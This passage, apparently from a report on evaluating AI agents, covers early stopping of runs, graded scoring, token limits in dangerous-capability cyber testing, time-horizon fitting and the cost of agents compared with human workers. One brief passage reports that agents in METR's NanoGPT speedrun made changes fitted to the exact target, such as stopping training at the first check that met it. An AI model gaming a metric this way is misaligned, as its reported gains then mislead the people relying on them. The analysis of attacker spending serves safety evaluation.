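Another way to save money is to start every task but stop each run when its result seems clear. Shi and colleagues describe an agent that fixed a bug with a one-line change at step 23, then kept testing for another 22 steps. Their system, EarlyEval, uses two small statistical models trained on more than 21,000 past runs. One estimates the chance that a run will succeed, and the other estimates the chance that it will fail. Their inputs include repeated actions, error messages and the text of recent commands, and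 on SWE-bench Verified also how closely the agent's work matches the known fix. When either estimate reaches a set threshold, EarlyEval stops the run and records the predicted result.

On SWE-bench Verified, a 95% threshold stopped about 35% of runs, and the predictions used to stop them were right 95% of the time. Stopping these runs saved 33% of input tokens and 29% of output tokens, which might cut the cost of a $760 pass by about $230. Agents' scores changed by 1.1 points on average. On Toolathlon, a test of tool use, a 90% threshold saved 44% of input tokens and changed scores by 0.9 points.

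Those two results can't show whether EarlyEval works with a new scaffold, because all the runs on each benchmark used the same scaffold. Terminal-Bench is a better test. At a 90% threshold, EarlyEval saved 25% of steps with a new model but only 7% with a new scaffold. Shi and colleagues recommend lowering the threshold to 85% for new scaffolds, which saves 18% of steps. But at that setting, nearly a third of the runs that EarlyEval predicted would succeed actually failed. Its predictions of failure were still right 92% of the time, so it is safer to use only those predictions.

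A much better agent might recover from situations where all the earlier ones got stuck, so stopping its run when EarlyEval predicts failure could hide the improvement that the evaluation was meant to find. EarlyEval also needs past runs on the same benchmark. Shi and colleagues intend teams to use it for comparing versions during development, and to do full runs for any score they publish.

### What pass-or-fail grading hides

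Evaluators can also get more information from runs they have already paid for. Pass-or-fail grading gives a barely adequate solution the same score as an excellent one, and Dong and colleagues show how this hides differences between the best agents.

The scores of the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified spanned 19.2 points in September 2024 but only 3.6 points two years later. By then, agents next to each other in the ranking were at most 1.4 points apart, while the benchmark can reliably detect only differences of about 6.3 points or more. For the median agent, stricter tests also rejected 17.7% of the fixes that had originally passed. Correcting for this reduced the number of agents tied for first place from 23 to five, but neighbouring agents were still too close to separate.

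The usual response to such ties is a harder benchmark. Dong and colleagues tested finer scoring instead, using ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests that gives each solution a numerical score. Those scores separated the top ten models into three statistically distinct groups. When Dong and colleagues recorded only whether each run matched the median human contestant, all ten tied, even though nearly half of all runs had beaten that human. Raising the pass mark to the contest winner's score separated the top ten into two groups, but 89% of the models from 2025 or earlier then scored zero on every task.

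Their proposed score keeps a strict pass-or-fail check, so an invalid solution gets zero. For a valid one, it compares a measured quantity *J*, such as running time, with a baseline and a strong reference solution:

*s* = log(*J*/*J*_baseline) / log(*J*_reference/*J*_baseline), limited to between 0 and 3.

If the baseline program takes 8 seconds and the reference takes 2, a program scores 0.5 if it takes 4 seconds, 1 if it takes 2, and 1.5 if it takes 1. Because the score is logarithmic, each halving of the time adds the same amount, and the limit of 3 stops a single task from dominating the average.

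Dong and colleagues report cost separately from this score, so buyers can decide how much extra quality is worth. When they combined the two for ALE-Bench, the result mostly ranked models by cost, and among newer models it correlated negatively (−0.35) with the contest's own rating. Changing the weight given to cost also reversed the order of almost every pair of neighbouring models.

The graded score suits only some benchmarks. Of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks, 18 measure a quantity, and Dong and colleagues found no such tasks in samples from SWE-bench Verified, τ²-bench and the desktop benchmark OSWorld. When they reran 13 of the 18 with four models, three models tied under pass-or-fail grading. On one task that all three always passed, the typical speedup was 10.9 times for Claude Opus 5 and 1.3 times for the other two, which only matched the reference solution. But across all 13 tasks, the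 graded score separated only one more pair of models than pass-or-fail grading, and that result was borderline. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, pass-or-fail grading separated the best models more clearly than the graded score.

Partial credit is an option for software tasks with no natural quantity to measure. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) grades each of its 100 tasks on a weighted list of criteria. Full marks are so rare that pass-or-fail grading would put four of its models between 1% and 4%. To limit the credit for a fix that misses something essential, task authors can mark some criteria as blockers, and failing one caps the score, for example at 60%. The weights and caps are the authors' judgements, so a small lead may depend on how they set them.

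## Setting spending limits when testing for dangerous capabilities

Evaluators can also save money by limiting what an agent may spend on each task. A low limit is often good enough for comparing products, since every agent has the same limit and most buyers want to limit spending anyway. It can be unsafe for judging risk, because an attacker can spend more than the test allowed.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, uses both low and high spending limits. In one comparison, AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 cybersecurity tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. This low limit is enough to measure how far one group of models trails another, but the result doesn't show what an attacker could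 do by letting GLM-5.2 run longer.

### Why attackers can outspend the test

An attacker may need to succeed only once, and may be able to tell when an attempt has worked. In an example with invented figures, evaluators test an agent on breaking into a computer system under four spending limits.

| Limit per run | Runs that succeed | Mean cost per run | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million tokens | 1% | $1 | $100 |
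| 10 million tokens | 10% | $4 | $40 |
| 50 million tokens | 30% | $15 | $50 |
| 200 million tokens | 35% | $42 | $120 |

An evaluator who makes ten runs at the lowest spending limit has a 90% chance of seeing no successes, and may conclude that the agent can't do the task. An attacker who keeps trying would pay about $100 per success at that limit, and only $40 at the next one up. If token prices later fell by 80%, the $40 would become $8. A company would probably reject a product that fails nine times out of ten, but this attacker would accept that failure rate at such a low price.

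Some attackers can't retry, because a failed attempt would alert the defenders. They would care more about the success rate of a single run than about the cost per success, so they might choose the highest limit even though it is poor value.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with the security company Irregular, found that real costs follow this pattern. At low limits, the cost per success is high because hardly any runs succeed. It falls as the limit rises, then climbs again when the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular suggest using the point where the cost per success is lowest to choose a limit. That is sensible for estimating the price of an attack, but it can understate what the agent can do. In the invented example, the lowest point is at 10 million tokens, where the success rate is less than a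 third of what the agent eventually reaches.

### How a time horizon is fitted

Forecasters often summarise an agent's ability as a time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used this method to calculate it:

1. Skilled people attempt each task. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that gives less weight to one very slow person.
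2. The agent attempts each task several times, and each run counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a numerical score, the pass mark is set at a human level of performance.
3. A curve is fitted to predict the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.

The curve is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, and *h* and *β* are the numbers that make the curve fit the results best. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. *β* measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.

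The 80% horizon on the same curve is *h* divided by 4^(1/*β*). Kwa and colleagues found that it was typically four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If it is five times shorter, *β* is about 0.86, and an agent with a 50% horizon of 8 hours has an 80% horizon of 1.6 hours.

On tasks as long as its 50% horizon, a model may always succeed at some and always fail at others, rather than having an even chance at each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

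Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each model's 50% horizon against its release date. For leading models from 2019 to early 2025, the horizon doubled about every 207 days.

### How the limit shortens the horizon

A run that the limit stops counts as a failure in the fit. This affects long tasks most because they generally need more tokens. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared the lengths of 211 METR software tasks and 78 AISI cyber tasks with the fewest tokens any agent had needed for each. A task ten times as long needed roughly five to ten times as many tokens, though individual tasks varied a lot.

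Suppose an agent has a 50% time horizon of 8 hours when nothing stops its runs early. Suppose also that a low spending limit removes a tenth of its successes on 1-hour tasks, half on 4-hour tasks and nine-tenths on 16-hour tasks.

| Task length | Success rate without the limit | Success rate with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 86% | 77% |
| 4 hours | 64% | 32% |
| 16 hours | 36% | 4% |

A curve fitted to the last column gives a 50% horizon of about 2.3 hours instead of 8, and an 80% horizon of just under one hour instead of 1.6. The agent has not changed, and the fitted curve may look reasonable, so a reader who sees only the horizon cannot detect the error.

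METR tries to avoid this by checking after each evaluation whether the model had enough tokens. A fixed limit can also make progress look slower than it is if newer models make better use of long runs, because it then prevents more of their successes.

### AISI's tests with larger limits

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of AISI's work, in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They tested six models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. They added earlier AISI results from two cyber benchmarks, with models released between April 2025 and April 2026. One is a set of "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which the agent must find hidden text by exploiting a security weakness. The other, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network.

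The last column of the table shows the average gain from raising the limit above the range that published tests normally use.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Usual limit (tokens) | AISI's limit (tokens) | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 86 | 6 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 100 | 6 | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 12 | 6 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
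| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 6 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 100 | 6 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| Capture-the-flag tasks | 71 | 10 | not compared | 50 million | not compared |
| The Last Ones | 1 | 5 | not compared | 100 million | not compared |

All the agents in the main experiment used the same simple scaffold. It summarised older parts of the conversation when they became too long, and let the agent submit up to 999 answers. The agent learned whether each answer was right in half the runs, and received only an acknowledgement in the rest. There were five runs per task in each condition, and a separate model stopped a run if the agent kept submitting equivalent answers.

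A run counted as successful if any of its answers was right, even when the agent had no way to identify the right one. The scores are therefore closest to what a user with a reliable checker could achieve.

The small gains on the two software benchmarks are measured from a higher starting point than the gain in AISI's July blog post, which says that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on them by about 25%. Some published tests already allow 7.3 million tokens on Terminal-Bench and 16 million on SWE-bench Pro, and most of the gain comes below those limits. An evaluator who chose a limit near the bottom of the usual range would still miss that gain.

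On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack. The plateau applies only to making a single run longer. When McFadyen and colleagues split the same number of tokens among ten separate runs, the share of conversations with at least one above-median answer rose from 50% to 78%, though someone would still have to pick out the good answer.

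**Late successes on cyber tasks.** In the March study, AISI's agents solved about 8% of the cyber tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the limit added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. The runs cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. On the capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models in McFadyen and colleagues' analysis were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

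For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the 80% horizon on AISI's cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. For one other recent model, it rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. The trend in horizons among models released over the previous year was about 60% steeper with the higher limit. McFadyen and colleagues' results help explain the steeper trend. Newer models solved harder tasks and solved them more consistently, and these improvements were larger and more widespread than reductions in token use.

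Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found a similar effect on different cyber tasks. The best models had a 50% horizon of about three hours with 2 million tokens, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that the horizon of one of them, GPT-5.3 Codex, rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus reran the model's failed tasks with 10 million tokens. Some of the increase may have come from the second attempt alone.

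AISI still uses the 2.5-million-token limit to track progress over time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, explains that without the limit, the best models solve so many tasks that AISI cannot calculate their horizons. The low limit keeps the test hard enough to compare models, but AISI states that results under this limit understate what the models can do.

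### Forecasting a 40-hour horizon under each limit

We can use AISI's figures to estimate how much the limit affects a forecast. If a horizon is now *H* hours and doubles every *D* months, it will reach 40 hours in *D* × log₂(40/*H*) months.

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon, measured with the low limit, had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. If the trend were 60% steeper, the horizon would double about every 2.9 months (4.7/1.6).

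| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Starting 80% horizon | 2 hours | 14 hours |
| Doublings needed to reach 40 hours | 4.3 | 1.5 |
| Doubling time | 4.7 months | 2.9 months |
| Time to reach 40 hours | 20.3 months | 4.4 months |

Counting from April 2026, when the newest models in AISI's data came out, models would reach the 40-hour horizon in about December 2027 under the low limit and about August 2026 under the high limit. About 13 of the 16 months between the two dates come from the higher starting point, and the other three from the steeper trend.

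These dates are only rough, for several reasons:

- **The two trends cover different periods.** The 4.7 months is an average since late 2024, while the 60% applies to models from a single year. Two of the newest models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well ahead of the older trend. If the doubling time with the low limit were really three months, the forecasts would be 13 months and about three months.
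- **The tasks are too short.** AISI's longest task in this suite takes a human about 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Even the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation. METR considers its own measurements above 16 hours unreliable.
- **The 2-hour figure may be too low.** In May, AISI reported that Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens. That is hard to reconcile with a 2-hour horizon for the best models, unless they failed many shorter tasks.
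- **The human times are uncertain.** AISI timed people on just over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. On METR's tasks, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in human times could change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed doubling times by less than 10%. An error like this would move both forecasts in the same direction.
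- **The choice of tasks affects the trend.** When METR (2026) expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.
- **Doublings may not be equally hard.** Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that METR's tasks hardly get more difficult for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but do get steadily harder beyond that. If cyber tasks are similar, some of the past growth was unusually easy, and both forecasts are too early.

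The August date has already passed, but AISI's tasks were too short to show whether the forecast was right. Progress has been fast. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that these two models broke into a better-defended simulated network in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. Success on one network does not establish an 80% horizon of 40 hours, but planning around the December 2027 date would be unwise. Since most models were still improving at 50 million tokens, even the earlier forecast may understate what a well-funded attacker could do.

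### How to choose and report limits

A test for dangerous capabilities could go as follows:

1. Decide which attackers matter and how much they could spend. Set the highest limit at least that high if the evaluation budget allows.
2. Run each task several times with that limit. Remove any cap on time or number of steps that would end runs sooner, and use a scaffold that can summarise long conversations.
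3. Record how many tokens each run had used when it succeeded. This gives the score at every lower limit without paying for more runs. Repeat a few tasks with a real low limit to check these scores.
4. Plot the score against the limit, with the limits spaced by a constant factor. If the result is a time horizon, fit it separately at several limits, such as 2.5, 10 and 50 million tokens.
5. Measure whether the curve is still rising at the end. If it is, call the score a lower bound.
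6. If the curve is flat, read some of the logs to find out why. The agent may have reached the limit of its ability, solved nearly everything, or been held back by the scaffold.
7. Publish the curve, the limits, the costs, and what the agent learned about whether its answers were right. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources on the benchmarks they used and found that 42 didn't give a token limit.

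For step 5, McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the highest limit with the score at half that limit:

*g* = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2.

*g* is the gain in score, in percentage points, for each tenfold increase in tokens. A curve is called flat if *g* is below 1. For example, if an agent scores 60% with 25 million tokens and 63% with 50 million, *g* is about 10, so 63% is clearly a lower bound on what the agent could score with more tokens.

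The rule is useful but very sensitive to chance. With five runs on each of FrontierMath's 12 tasks, a single late success raises *g* to 5.5. On the 71 capture-the-flag tasks, two late successes in 355 runs raise it above 1. A flat curve can also mislead, because even if none of 60 runs succeeds in the second half of its allowance, the true share of late successes could still be almost 5%. Evaluators should therefore report the number of late successes along with *g*, and describe a flat curve as a plateau for that scaffold and those tasks, not as proof that the model can do no more.

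Cheaper tests are enough for some purposes. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens were enough to distinguish successive generations of models. Their full evaluation used five runs on each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run. But they found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model could solve, and those tasks matter most in a test for dangerous capabilities.

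### Would unlimited spending make every model look dangerous?

One objection to high limits is that any model might eventually succeed if someone spent enough, so the test would no longer separate dangerous models from harmless ones.

The evidence so far mostly suggests that higher spending limits don't fully make up for a weaker model. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped making progress early in the attack, even with up to 100 million tokens. MIRI, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, finds in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that performance eventually levels off for models from every release period it examines. Models trained with more computing power also score higher at any given limit. On AISI's cyber tasks, higher limits widened the gap between old and new models.

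Raising the token limit also brings diminishing returns. If each doubling of the limit adds two percentage points, an agent that starts at 5% would need about six million times as many tokens to reach 50%. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) finds that, at large token budgets, agents gain less from continuing a run than from starting new independent attempts.

The objection is right about tasks that an agent can solve by guessing. An agent with unlimited attempts at a four-digit code will always find it, and so would a simple program. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam for this reason. Even on the remaining questions, answering repeatedly raised the agent's score by 25 points when it learned whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when it didn't. Evaluators can guard against this by giving a simple guessing program or an older, weaker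 model the same number of attempts. If the program or older model does as well, the new model has added little to the danger.

Evaluators can also set high limits without allowing unlimited spending. A safety threshold can include a price, such as a 20% chance of completing a particular attack for less than $1,000. A model that could do this only for $10 million would not cross that threshold, though it might still worry a government that expects attacks from other states. As prices fall, evaluators can use the same curve to work out when the model would cross the threshold.

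## Judging whether rising agent costs weaken time-horizon forecasts

An agent tested with a high spending limit may complete a task at a price few users would pay, and its time horizon doesn't show that price. If the cost of reaching each new horizon grows faster than the horizon, a forecast could be right about when an ability first appears but years too early about when people can afford to use it.

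### Ord's argument

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, makes this argument in roughly four steps:

1. Agents' time horizons have grown exponentially for about seven years.
2. METR's published horizons show the best performance it can get from each model, whatever the cost.
3. The cost of that performance has plausibly grown exponentially too. Over the same seven years, models became about 4,000 times larger and generated about 100,000 times as many tokens per task, though efficiency gains offset part of this.
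4. If costs are growing faster than horizons, the best agents are becoming more expensive relative to people. Part of the trend then comes from spending that can't keep rising, and practical use will fall further behind it.

The fourth step depends on whether the cost per task is growing faster than the time horizon. Ord proposes checking this by measuring an agent's "hourly" cost, which is the cost of a task at the agent's 50% horizon divided by the hours a person would need for it. Suppose the horizon doubles every four months and the cost per task doubles every three. After a year, the horizon is 8 times longer and the cost per task is 16 times higher, so the hourly cost has doubled.

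Ord used a chart from METR's evaluation of GPT-5 that plots the time horizon each model reached as its spending limit rose. Ord could not use METR's total spending because METR often keeps spending long after an agent has stopped improving.

| | Hourly cost at a shorter horizon | Hourly cost near the model's full horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| GPT-5 | $13 (45 minutes) | $120 (2 hours) |
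| o3 | $40 | $350 (1.5 hours) |
| Human software engineer | $120 | $120 |

By these figures, GPT-5 needed about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour one, which is about 25 times as much money for a task less than three times as long. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord considered this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially.

The evidence has several weaknesses, most of which Ord points out. The chart covers only a few models, and Ord did not plot hourly cost against release date or fit a trend. METR estimated the costs of o3 and GPT-5, the two most expensive models, from the prices of the older o1, so its estimates may be several times too high. Some agents also submitted their answers only when they had nearly reached the limit, which distorts their curves.

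In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR warns that comparing models' token use can mislead because their scaffolds and connections to the provider differ. METR gave this model 32 million tokens per attempt, partly because its connection used more tokens for each action, but its performance improved little beyond 5 million.

By February 2026, Ord was more cautious. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), he described the METR data as giving only "weak evidence of a noisy trend".

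### Longer tasks or more spending on the same task

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* gives two reasons why the cost of running agents can rise. Agents may be doing longer tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them, or they may cost more relative to a person doing the same task. Only the second brings agents closer to being too expensive to use.

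Suppose one agent does a one-hour task for $4 and its successor does a four-hour task for $16. At Ord's rate of $120 an hour, a person would cost $120 and $480, so both agents cost about 3% as much as a person. The cost has quadrupled, but progress like this could continue without making agents less competitive. If the successor cost $160 instead, that would be 33% of the cost of a person, and another tenfold rise in that ratio would make agents more expensive than people.

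Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind, with exceptions such as gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But its charts use made-up data, so they illustrate the distinction but don't show which kind of progress occurred. The distinction doesn't refute Ord, because hourly cost already accounts for task length. Dividing Ord's figures by $120 gives the ratio that Redwood Research wants to track, and the two disagree about whether that ratio is rising.

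### The estimate of 3% of human cost

An analysis on Redwood Research's blog examines this in more detail, using METR's published data. For each model, the author took successful runs on tasks about 0.8 to 1.3 times as long as the model's 50% horizon, estimated each run's cost from its token count and the model's price, and divided that by the human cost of the same task. Recent leading models cost roughly 3% as much as a person, and the ratio had not risen from one leading model to the next.

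The author also calculated an affordable horizon, meaning the longest task that an agent has at least a 50% chance of completing within a set share of the human cost. This horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months with caps of 1/4 and 1/32 of the human cost, and with no cap. The tightest caps excluded some models, so those trends rest on fewer data points.

The results differ so much from Ord's mainly because the costs in METR's chart are spending limits applied to every task, not the amounts agents typically spent. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but its fitted horizon reached that range only when the limit was above $10. The fit uses all the tasks, so successes on tasks of 4 to 16 hours help raise the horizon, and the limit has to be high enough to cover their cost.

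Ord's method therefore divides a budget for very long tasks by the length of a shorter task. If an agent completes a four-hour task for $16, it costs $4 an hour. Dividing the $16 by a horizon of 1.6 hours instead gives $10 an hour. The analysis estimates that the method overstates typical hourly costs by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model. Because the error varies so much between models, it could create a trend where none exists.

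This objection is convincing for buyers, who pay for the tokens an agent uses rather than for the limit. Ord's figures still matter for how METR runs its tests, because a $1.29 limit on every task would have produced a much shorter horizon for GPT-5.

The 3% figure is probably too low as an estimate of what a company would pay, for three reasons:

- **Failures.** It counts only successful runs. At the 50% horizon, there is about one failed run for every success, so the cost per success is 6% of the human cost if failures cost the same as successes, and 18% if they cost five times as much. When the author included failures, the ratio rose noticeably for o1-preview, o1 and o3 but changed little for most other models.
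- **Checking.** If finding out whether a run succeeded takes 15% of the time needed to do the task, checking two attempts adds another 30%.
- **Human times.** METR believes that its human times are probably longer than an expert would need, because the people it timed knew less about the task than professionals know about their own work. If a professional needed a third of the time, 3% would become 9%.

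If failures cost as much as successes, a professional works three times as fast, and checks take 15% of that professional's time, the total is 48% of the human cost. The agent is still cheaper than a person, but by much less.

The cost estimates could also be too high. METR recorded only total tokens for most runs, so the author priced them at the average of the input and output rates, without the discount for cached text. For the invented 30-round run used earlier, this method would give 36¢ instead of 6.8¢. The author checked the method against a few runs with known exact costs and found it reasonable.

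These problems affect the level of the ratio more than its trend, and Ord's argument depends on the trend. The analysis is better evidence than Ord's because it uses more models and newer ones. But it is not independent of Redwood Research's reply, since both appeared on the same blog. Ord commented on a draft, which doesn't imply that he agreed with it. The February remark about weak evidence came before the analysis.

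### METR's expenditure horizon

METR's software tasks are mostly self-contained, and the 3% estimate covers only the cost of the model. Research can also require expensive experiments. *Expenditure Horizon* (METR, 2026) proposes a measure that includes their cost. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it and a person would make equal progress on a problem. The agent is better value on smaller budgets, and the person is on larger ones.

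The measure assumes that agents' returns diminish faster than people's. If an agent did better than people at every budget, there would be no crossing point. In its review of ability measures, METR (2026) notes that evaluators could still compare what an agent and a person would each spend to reach the same score.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight graphics processors. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

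To estimate the human cost of improving the time, METR asked two leading contestants about six of their records, which had taken about 142 hours in total and improved the time by 9.8%, or about 14 hours per percentage point. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the hours behind every record, then raised the model's estimates by 58% because they were too low for the six known cases. This gave about 16 hours per point, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500.

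The figure covers only labour, while the agents' costs include computing. This probably makes little difference, because the two contestants each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for about 25 records between them. That is roughly $300 a record, compared with about $3,500 of labour for each of the six. The time spent reading, thinking and talking to other contestants is a larger uncertainty. One contestant put it at about 500 hours over a year.

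Six models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.8, each had one run starting from record 78, a time of 85.56 seconds. They could spend up to $10,000 over five days and use 32 processors for experiments. These experiments made up about 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR then retested the agents' solutions because timings vary and some of the apparent gains could be luck.

Retesting showed that GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had made no real progress, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. GPT-5.5 had improved the time by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. If Opus 4.8 used its full $10,000 budget, each percentage point of improvement cost about $6,700, nearly three times the estimated human cost.

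The contest's maintainer judged that about 70% of the two models' changes were good enough to merge into the project, but these accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer particularly liked a change by GPT-5.5 to how the program loads data. Other changes, such as stopping training at the first check that reached the contest's target, were too closely fitted to that exact target.

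The results are sensitive to the estimated human cost:

| Human cost per percentage point | Opus 4.8's expenditure horizon | GPT-5.5's expenditure horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Raising the human cost from $1,000 to $2,500 makes Opus 4.8's horizon more than 27 times longer, because the point where people match it then falls much further along its curve. The increase also changes which model is ahead. The $14,400 figure is above METR's spending limit for a run, so it must depend on an assumption about what the agent would have achieved with more money.

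Contamination is another concern. METR discarded earlier runs that started from record 12, because some models remembered later improvements. When METR asked, no model showed knowledge of anything after record 78. But METR doesn't know whether OpenAI or Anthropic trained their models on the contest.

The experiment supports part of Ord's argument. Once spending passed a few thousand dollars, these agents were worse value than people, and their total contribution was tiny compared with the roughly $250,000 of labour that METR estimates people had put into the contest. But the newer models stayed competitive at higher budgets than GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 did, which is the opposite of what Ord feared. The experiment ran each model only once, on one problem, so it is weak evidence of a trend.

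The low horizons don't contradict the 3% estimate, since people had already found the easy improvements before the agents started. The contest tests whether agents can add to highly optimised work, while METR's time-horizon tasks mostly test whether they can do what a skilled newcomer could do.

The results are also out of date. The Decoder's article on the experiment notes that METR had not tested Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. The experiment also did not cover people working with agents, which is how most researchers use them.

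### Falling prices and rising bills

A new ability may be too expensive when it first appears and become affordable later. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that every model in Ord's comparison was among the best when it came out, so the comparison can't show how quickly the cost of an existing ability falls.

In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath's advanced maths problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, but the total cost still fell to about a third in eight months. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that such costs generally fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. At that rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost between $500 and $2,000 in two years.

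Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues measured this trend in *The Price of Progress* (2025), using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They compared models that offered the best score for their price and estimated how quickly the cost of a given score fell. They also examined how much of the improvement in the best scores came with higher spending.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost for the same score | 90% interval | How much faster the best scores rose than scores adjusted for cost |
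|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 | 48% |
| AIME practice problems (maths) | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 | 14% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 | 12% |

Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Both trends can hold at once. If the price of computing falls tenfold but setting the next record takes a hundred times as much of it, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

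The last column suggests that higher spending contributed much more to progress on science questions than on the software benchmark, which is the closest to METR's tasks. But the software estimates come from only 13 data points, and their interval includes no fall in costs at all. Epoch AI also warns that benchmarks may exaggerate the fall in costs, because small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do especially well on benchmarks.

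We can use these trends to express Ord's concern as an estimated delay. If an ability first appears at *R* times an affordable price, and its price falls by a factor of *f* each year, it becomes affordable after log *R*/log *f* years. With *R* = 10 and *f* = 5, the wait is about 17 months.

Ord's argument also implies that *R* is growing. If *R* doubles each year while prices for existing abilities fall fivefold, each year of progress adds about five months to the wait for new abilities to become affordable. When the published horizon doubles every four months, the affordable horizon would then double about every 5.7 months. It would fall steadily further behind the published trend but would still grow exponentially.

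Price cuts may help less with tasks far beyond an agent's horizon. In *Agent Economics*, Stakenborg (2026) assumes that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. The agent's success rate then halves each time the task lengthens by one horizon, so its cost per success grows exponentially with task length, while a person's cost grows only in proportion to it.

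Suppose an agent has a two-hour horizon, a constant failure rate per minute, and a cost per attempt that is 3% of a person's. If identifying the successes costs nothing, the agent is cheaper than a person on tasks of up to about 10 hours. A tenfold price cut extends that limit to about 17 hours, while doubling the horizon extends it to about 20. The limit may be less sharp, since Ord accepts later evidence that the failure rate per minute declines as tasks get longer.

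### Which forecasts depend on cost

| Forecast | How much affordability matters | Cost to compare with |
|---|---|---|
| Companies widely replace staff with agents | A great deal | Wages, after counting failures and checking |
| AI companies automate their own research | Somewhat | The value of faster progress, including the cost of experiments |
| Criminals run cheap attacks on thousands of targets | A great deal | The small expected gain from each target |
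| A well-funded group carries out one severe attack | Little, up to the size of its budget | The value of success to that group |

A forecast of widespread automation should use a time horizon with a cost cap, such as a quarter of the human cost. On METR's tasks, such a cap has made little difference to the trend so far. Even if the ratio of agent cost to human cost started doubling every year from 3%, agents would take about five years to become as expensive as people, although the added cost of failures and checking would close much of that gap.

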